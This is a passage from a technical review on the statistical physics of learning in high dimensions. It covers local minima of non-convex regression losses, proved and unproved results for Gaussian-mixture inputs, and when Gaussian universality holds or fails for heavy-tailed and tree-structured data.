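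For regression with a suitable non-convex loss, they prove that this happens once $n/d$ exceeds a constant. Earlier general results needed $n$ to be at least of order $d\log d$. The result covers only minima within a fixed distance of the true weights. With the Tukey loss, which is flat for large errors, there may be other minima much further away with considerably higher training loss.

The constant in the proof is larger than necessary. Montanari and Saeed conjecture, from heuristic arguments and numerical solutions, that the true threshold is where $\Lambda$ reaches 1, which is at $\alpha\approx5$ in their main Tukey example. In simulations with 10,000 data points, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the trained weights came very close to zero as $\alpha$ fell towards 5, which supports the conjecture.

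Below the threshold, the expected number of minima is exponentially large, but rare data sets dominate this expectation, much as rare draws dominate the average of the partition function. A large expected number therefore does not show that a typical data set has many minima.

### Which mixture results lack a proof

The table lists the inputs and networks that each result covers.

| Work | Inputs | Network and loss | Result |
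|---|---|---|---|
| Mignacco and colleagues | Two clusters | One linear unit, convex loss | Errors of the minimiser, proved |
| Akhtiamov and colleagues | General mixture | Binary classifier, convex loss | Comparison theorem for unequal covariances, proved |
| Loureiro and colleagues | $K$ clusters | Several linear outputs, convex loss | Errors of the minimiser, proved |
| *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* | Single Gaussian | One unit, non-convex loss | Global minimum, proved if the stability condition holds |
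| Montanari and Saeed | Single Gaussian | One unit, non-convex loss | Statistics of local minima, proved with enough data |
| Montanari and Zhou | Single Gaussian | Finite number of units, non-convex loss | Errors reached by one algorithm, proved |
| Annesi and colleagues | Single Gaussian | Wide tree committee, square loss | Replica prediction, not proved |

None of the proofs covers the minimiser when a non-linear hidden layer is trained on a mixture. The general saddle-point equations in Cui's review are therefore unproved in this case, and so are their applications to XOR networks and denoising autoencoders. For the autoencoders, the main evidence is that the equations agree closely with simulations. The XOR network solved by hand is an exception, because its trained weights are eigenvectors of a random matrix.

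Parts of this gap look easier to close. If there is one non-linear unit and all clusters have identity covariance, a point from cluster $k$ is $\mu_k+z$, with $z$ drawn from the same Gaussian for every cluster. Once the mean fields $m_k$ are fixed, the clusters only shift the argument of the loss, and the remaining problem has single-Gaussian inputs. The combined proof should then extend to this case, with a final minimisation over the $m_k$. For unequal covariances, the theorem of Akhtiamov and colleagues could provide the lower bound.

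The case of several trained hidden units is harder to prove. The message-passing half of the argument is available, since Loureiro and colleagues already handle weight matrices and separate blocks for each cluster. The other half seems to lack a sharp lower bound on the risk for a weight matrix with a non-convex loss.

The theorem of Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi does not fill the gap, because it describes online training and not the minimiser of a risk.

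### The global minimum and the end point of gradient descent

Even a correct replica formula describes the global minimum, while gradient descent may stop at a different minimum. A slightly negative ridge penalty is an extreme example. With a convex loss that grows more slowly than quadratically, such as the Huber loss, and any $\lambda<0$, the risk falls without limit as the weights grow, so no finite global minimum exists. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* finds the lowest risk at each fixed length of the weight vector. For $\lambda$ between a negative critical value and zero, this curve has a local minimum at a finite length, followed by a barrier. In simulations at $d=1000$, gradient descent reached this minimum when the initial weight vector was short and diverged when its length was beyond the barrier.

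The distinction doesn't matter when all the relevant local minima have the same statistics. Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent on the Tukey loss from 30 random starts for each data set, at $d=200$. All the runs ended at the same weights above the conjectured threshold, but different starts gave very different weights below it. In a separate experiment at $d=500$, the formulas accurately predicted both the training loss and the estimation error above the threshold.

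Below such a threshold, there may be no efficient algorithm for finding the global minimum, so it is more useful to ask which training and test errors can be achieved in a reasonable time. Montanari and Zhou address this for any finite number of hidden units, with inputs from a single standard Gaussian and labels that depend on a few projections of the input. Their setting includes two-layer networks with trained output weights. One writes the hidden weights in terms of an orthonormal basis of $r$ directions and optimises first over the basis, then over the remaining finite set of numbers.

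Their algorithm has two stages. The first is ordinary message passing, which converges to a fixed point partly aligned with the teacher. The second takes many small steps, each orthogonal to the earlier ones. These steps lower the training loss but do not change the alignment with the teacher. The test error depends only on that alignment, so it stays the same.

Montanari and Zhou prove exact formulas for this algorithm's training and test errors. They expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach a lower training error, but do not prove it. For related spin-glass models, other researchers have proved matching limits for algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data.

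For one unit and one teacher direction, they also show that with enough data, the replica-symmetric formula describes the global minimiser and the two-stage algorithm reaches the same errors. This holds for $\alpha$ above some finite value, under technical conditions that include the requirement that unlimited data would reveal the teacher's direction exactly.

The comparison of the theory with gradient descent used a single ReLU teacher with very noisy labels, 100 dimensions and 20,000 data points. The student maximised the correlation between its output and the labels, with weights of fixed length. Projected gradient descent, which rescales the weights to this length after every step, came close to the predicted training and test errors of the two-stage algorithm. This is encouraging because gradient descent is not designed to be optimal and has not been proved to do as well.

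However, both methods had a clearly higher test error than message passing designed to estimate the teacher's weights as accurately as possible. The gap was largest when the noise was strong relative to the amount of data. It also grew when the student's activation contained a large quadratic or cubic term that did not match the teacher's. In these cases, part of the excess error comes from minimising the training loss, so a better optimiser would not remove it.

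## Applying the formulas to data that are not Gaussian mixtures

The saddle-point equations can predict the error of a classifier even when its training data do not come from a Gaussian mixture, as with photographs of clothes and handwritten digits. The equations need only the mean and covariance of each cluster, which one can estimate from the data. The prediction is good when the local field of a new point is nearly Gaussian within each class, but otherwise it can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

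### Inserting estimated means and covariances

The procedure treats each class as one cluster, with its mean and covariance estimated from the data. It solves the equations at several sample sizes and compares the predicted learning curve with the errors of classifiers trained on the real data. The estimated covariances generally have different eigenvectors, so the procedure requires the version of the equations with $d\times d$ matrices.

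Estimating the cluster means and covariances takes many more points than the training runs do. For two clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$ with $\|\mu\|=1$, a mean estimated from $n=2d$ points has a squared length of about 1.5, because sampling noise adds $d/n$. Using this mean in the formulas would lower the calculated best possible error from 16 to 11 per cent. Sampling noise also distorts the covariances. In 784 dimensions, if every true eigenvalue is 1, the eigenvalues estimated from 1000 points range from about 0.01 to 3.6. With 35,000 points they range from 0.7 to 1.3.

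Loureiro and colleagues tested their formulas on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which each contain 70,000 images of 784 pixels. They divided MNIST into even and odd digits, and Fashion-MNIST into clothes and accessories. They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss and a ridge penalty, using $\lambda=0.05$ for MNIST and $\lambda=1$ for Fashion-MNIST, and tested it on the remaining images. They modeled each class as a single Gaussian, even though the even class includes five different digits.

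Loureiro and colleagues also trained the classifier on synthetic points drawn from a Gaussian mixture with the estimated means and covariances. If the theoretical results differ from those on the synthetic points, the dimension is too small or the equations contain a mistake, whereas a mismatch between the synthetic points and the images means the images are not Gaussian enough. On both data sets, the test error and training loss agreed well across the theory, synthetic points and images, although they do not quantify the remaining gap. The agreement persisted when they first passed the images through a layer of random features with the error function as activation, for several ratios of features to pixels.

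Using a separate Gaussian for each class was important. Earlier studies fitted one Gaussian to all the data, which worked for least-squares regression on real data but, as Loureiro and colleagues note, gave considerable deviations for classification.

### Why non-Gaussian data can give the same errors

Gaussian universality means that replacing the data with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance does not change the limiting training and test errors. For a mixture, this means replacing each cluster with Gaussian data of that cluster's mean and covariance.

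The replica calculation uses the Gaussian distribution of the data in only one step, where it replaces a point $x$ with its local fields. As with random features, each field is a weighted sum of many terms, so it is approximately Gaussian if the coordinates of $x$ depend only weakly on one another and no single weight dominates. This holds even if each coordinate takes only two values. The fields' mean and covariance within cluster $k$ are still $m_k$ and $q_k$, so the rest of the calculation does not change. The same reasoning applies to training points, because the leave-one-out argument starts from the field $\omega$ of a point under weights trained without it.

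The difficult part of a proof is showing that training does not select one of the exceptional directions in which the data look non-Gaussian. Many proofs therefore assume this. *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (Zhang, Louart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such result for mixtures. Dandi and colleagues proved in 2023 that a Gaussian mixture can replace the data if projections of the data are Gaussian within each cluster.

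### When a single Gaussian can replace the mixture

Sometimes the clusters themselves do not matter. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* studies linear models trained on mixtures whose labels come from a teacher with weights $w_\star$, not from the clusters. Suppose that the teacher's mean field $w_\star^\top\mu_k/\sqrt d$ vanishes in every cluster, and that a similar overlap involving the covariances also vanishes. A teacher with random weights satisfies both conditions. With a ridge penalty, and a loss and teacher that are unchanged when labels and fields both change sign, the following results hold:

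- The cluster means have no effect on the limiting training and test errors.
- If the clusters share a covariance, a single Gaussian with that covariance gives the same errors.
- If $\lambda\to0$ as well and the risk has a unique minimiser, even the covariance drops out, and standard Gaussian inputs give the same errors.

With the square loss, a noisy linear teacher, $\lambda\to0$ and $\alpha>1$, the mean squared training error is the label-noise variance times $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, even when the clusters have different covariances, but there is no such general formula for the test error.

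The paper tested these results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, but replaced the real labels with ones from a random teacher. After a random-features layer, the training and test errors of both ridge regression and logistic classification followed the single-Gaussian curves. On the raw images, the training error of ridge regression still matched, but the test error clearly deviated, probably because the clusters in the raw images have different covariances, which the random layer makes more alike.

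Correlation between the labels and the clusters changes the result. For ridge regression on two clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$ with a linear teacher, the paper gives the exact correction. Both errors equal those for standard Gaussian inputs multiplied by

$$1-\pi^2A,\qquad \pi=\frac{w_\star^\top\mu}{\sqrt d},$$

where $A$ depends on $\alpha$, $\lambda$, the noise and the lengths of $\mu$ and $w_\star$. At $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda=1$, with $\|\mu\|=1$, noiseless labels and a teacher of length $\sqrt d$ pointing along $\mu$, the errors are 20 per cent lower than for standard Gaussian inputs. With a strong enough penalty, $A$ becomes negative and the errors are higher.

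For this loss and teacher, a single Gaussian still works if its covariance is that of the whole mixture, $I+\mu\mu^\top$, where the distance between the centres adds variance along $\mu$. Putting this covariance into the standard ridge regression formula reproduces the factor $1-\pi^2A$ exactly. Other losses generally depend on more than the overall covariance. In classification by cluster, the cluster determines the label, which is why the image tests of Loureiro and colleagues needed one Gaussian per class.

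### A criterion for when universality fails

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, trace the problem to a single direction. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the trained weights $\hat w$ over many training sets. For a new point $x$,

$$\frac{\hat w^\top x}{\sqrt d}\;\approx\;\frac{\bar w^\top x}{\sqrt d}+\tau z,$$

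where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $x$, and $\tau$ measures how much the weights vary between training sets. The second term is Gaussian because this variation is the sum of small effects from many training points. The field is therefore Gaussian exactly when $\bar w^\top x$ is. To apply this to a class in real data, one can plot a histogram of the fields of held-out points from that class and compare it with a Gaussian.

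A made-up example illustrates the possible error. Suppose that half the points of a class have a mean field of 0 and the other half a mean field of 2, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 around each mean. The class as a whole has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.12, so a Gaussian fit predicts that 19 per cent of its points fall on the wrong side of zero, but the true figure is 25 per cent. The fit can also overestimate this fraction. With mean fields of 0.5 and 1.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.25, it predicts 3.7 per cent, but the true figure is 1.1 per cent.

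The errors can be universal even when the field is not Gaussian. For the square loss and a linear teacher, the test error depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs. Yaakoubi and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 training points in 30 dimensions, where the coordinates were independent and each had a two-peaked distribution. When they replaced part of the square loss with the absolute error, Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance no longer gave the right test error. On MNIST, predictions that assumed a Gaussian field also did not match the measured performance, while the corrected distribution followed the histogram of the fields.

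These results rely on a conjectured extension of Gordon's inequality to non-Gaussian data. The formula for the field also assumes that the trained weights are approximately Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues have since proved a similar formula without either assumption. Their theorem covers smooth convex losses with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, and either strongly convex penalties or the lasso, under some further conditions. The data must satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function of a data point by a constant times its mean squared gradient. The test error is then

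$$\epsilon_g\approx\mathbb E_{x,y}\,Q\!\left(\frac{y\,\bar w^\top x}{\tau\sqrt d}\right),$$

with an average over the actual distribution of the data, not a Gaussian fit.

They compared this formula with the mixture equations on the task of predicting whether a diamond costs more than \$3,000 from its other attributes. They turned the attributes into features with a fixed map, smoothed them with Gaussian noise and added coordinates of pure noise, for a total of 256 dimensions. They then trained a logistic classifier with a lasso penalty on 512 points. With one Gaussian per class, the equations of Loureiro and colleagues correctly predicted the error on points drawn from the fitted mixture, but not on the original data. With ten Gaussians per class, there was still a visible gap between the predicted and measured errors on the original data. The new formula's predictions closely matched the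 measured errors.

Adding more clusters is not always a practical remedy. A Gaussian mixture can approximate any distribution, but it may need a very large number of clusters, and the theory assumes that $K$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

### Heavy-tailed clusters

Universality also fails if the distance of the points from their cluster centre varies too much. In a Gaussian cluster with covariance $I$, this distance is close to $\sqrt d$ for nearly every point. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, instead gave each point its own random variance:

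$$x=y\mu+\sqrt\Delta\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Depending on the distribution of $\Delta$, the clusters can have power-law tails and even infinite covariance. For a fixed $\Delta$ the point is still Gaussian, so the replica calculation needs few changes. If $q$ and $V$ are defined for unit variance, the field has variance $q\Delta$ instead of $q$, the proximal operator uses $V\Delta$ instead of $V$, and every average includes an average over $\Delta$. The predictions agreed closely with simulations at $d=1000$ for the square and logistic losses.

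With the covariance held at $I$, heavy tails made the test error lower than the Gaussian equations predict. The effect can be computed for the rule that averages the labelled points, when $\|\mu\|=1$ and each noise coordinate follows a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. At $\alpha=2$ the Gaussian formula predicts an error of 20.7 per cent, but the true error is 15.6 per cent. Even with $\mu$ known, the formula predicts 15.9 per cent and the true error is 11.5 per cent. Most points are closer to their centre than in a Gaussian cluster, with a median $\Delta$ of 0.6, and a few distant points account for the rest of the variance.

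The best training method also changes. For two equally likely Gaussian clusters with the same isotropic covariance, an infinitely strong ridge penalty was optimal because it gave every point equal weight. With heavy tails, a point with a large $\Delta$ carries less information about $\mu$ and should get less weight. In the Student example, weighting each point by $1/\Delta$ would lower the error from 15.6 to 13.7 per cent. The square loss with a finite penalty also gives such points less weight, since it multiplies the force from each point by $1/(1+V\Delta)$. This probably explains why Adomaityte and colleagues found a finite optimal $\lambda$, which grew without limit as the clusters became Gaussian.

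Heavy tails also make the training data easier to separate. For the Student example, their formula gives a separability threshold of $\alpha^*\approx4.8$, compared with 3.7 for Gaussian clusters of the same covariance.

Heavy tails can increase the test error. When Adomaityte and colleagues mixed points of infinite variance into Gaussian clusters, the test error was lowest with no such points. With random labels and $\lambda\to0$, however, the square training loss keeps its universal value of $(\alpha-1)/(2\alpha)$ for $\alpha>1$, even for clusters of infinite covariance.

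### Heavy tails in individual coordinates

In the model above, a single random number scales all the coordinates of a point. The problem is harder when each coordinate has its own heavy tail, as with a sensor that sometimes records a spike. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) analysed this case for linear regression with a convex loss in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-tailed Data*. The inputs have independent entries that exceed a large value $t$ with probability proportional to $t^{-\theta}$, where $0<\theta<2$, so their variance is infinite.

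For such entries, the largest of $d$ values is of order $d^{1/\theta}$, the same order as their whole sum. A single entry can therefore make up a sizeable part of the local field, and the central limit theorem does not apply. A few training points also strongly influence each weight, and these points differ from weight to weight. A finite set of summary statistics can no longer describe the problem. Takanami and colleagues replace these statistics with a probability distribution over functions, each describing how the loss responds to a change in one weight. Their predictions matched simulations.

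Because Gaussian inputs have a finite variance, no choice of covariance can imitate this model, and the error follows different laws as the amount of data grows:

| | Gaussian inputs | Independent heavy-tailed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction error | Falls like $\alpha^{-1/2}$ | Falls like $\alpha^{-1/\theta}$ |
| Probability of an error above a fixed size | Falls exponentially in $\alpha$ | Falls like $1/\alpha$ |

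For $\theta=1$, four times as much data reduces the typical error by a factor of four instead of two. When a training point has a very large entry, the corresponding weight can be estimated almost without noise. But a new point may have a large entry at a coordinate whose weight estimate is still inaccurate, which produces a large error.

Takanami and colleagues also find a new kind of universality, in which the limiting error depends on the distribution of the entries only through the exponent $\theta$ and the constant in front of $t^{-\theta}$. In simulations, Pareto and Student distributions with the same tails gave the same errors. For independent entries with light tails, only the mean and variance matter, as in the Gaussian theory.

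### Data generated by a tree

The Gaussian equations are least accurate on data in which a few hidden variables affect every coordinate. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) studies a simple example. The label is a random sign at the root of a binary tree. Each child node takes its parent's sign, flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$. After $\ell$ generations, the $d=2^\ell$ signs at the bottom form the input, from which a linear classifier has to recover the label.

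With unlimited data, the classifier weights every coordinate equally, so it takes a majority vote. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.146, this vote carries information about the root however deep the tree is. The sum of the signs does not become Gaussian, because one flip near the root can change half of the coordinates. If exactly one of the two top branches flips, the two halves of the tree favor opposite signs and the vote is right half the time. If both flip, the vote is usually wrong. Together, these two cases make the error at least $\varepsilon$.

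A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance gives a very different answer. In the limit of a deep tree, its error is

$$Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(1-2\varepsilon)^2-1}{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^2}}\right).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the formula gives about $7\times10^{-7}$, while the true error is at least 1 per cent, more than ten thousand times larger. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ it gives 3.5 per cent, and the true error is at least 5 per cent. The two agree only close to the threshold of 0.146. The saddle-point equations therefore also underestimate the test error of a classifier trained with the logistic loss, by orders of magnitude at small $\varepsilon$.

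To correct this, Garnier-Brun and colleagues keep the exact distribution of the data along the direction of the majority vote and treat all other directions as Gaussian. They have not proved that the other directions become Gaussian, but their predictions agreed very well with simulations on trees with 64 to 16,384 coordinates. The idea is the same as for heavy-tailed clusters, where fixing the variance $\Delta$ left a Gaussian problem.

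The tree also violates the scaling assumptions behind the mixture formulas. Below the threshold, the length of the mean vector and the variance along it both grow with $d$, whereas the theory keeps them bounded. This has two consequences:

- **Slow convergence.** For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the variance of the normalised vote still differs from its limit by 3 per cent at 16,384 coordinates. The usual correction of order $1/d$ would be less than 0.01 per cent. The theory therefore has to use the actual depth of the tree.
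- **Early learning.** For $\varepsilon=0.12$, the classifier begins to find the majority vote with only about $d^{0.58}$ points. In a very deep tree, it reaches nearly the accuracy of the vote while $n/d$ is still close to zero. With a weak ridge penalty, the test error then rises to a peak when $n$ is of order $d$, and falls again. A calculation that starts at fixed $n/d$ misses the first drop in the error entirely.

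### What changes with a trained hidden layer

Nearly all of these results are for linear models with convex losses, including random-features models. For a fully trained non-linear layer, the main evidence on real data is a test of denoising autoencoders on images, where the replica predictions were mostly accurate.

A few trained hidden units do not in themselves prevent the formulas from applying. The calculation then requires $r$ local fields, rather than one, to be jointly Gaussian within each cluster, and the central limit theorem applies in the same way. The greater risk is that training a hidden layer can select directions in which the data are not Gaussian.

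For example, the autoencoder's ReLU units find the hidden direction $v$ in data whose structure is invisible to PCA. If one fitted a single Gaussian to those data and used it in the equations, the predicted overlap with $v$ would be zero at every sample size. The replica equations need the full distribution of the data to predict correctly that the units find $v$.

Classification has the same problem when the classes differ only in higher-order statistics, as in the hardest task of Székely and colleagues. The two fitted Gaussians would be identical, so the formulas would give an error of 50 per cent for any amount of data, even though trained two-layer networks can learn the task given enough data points.
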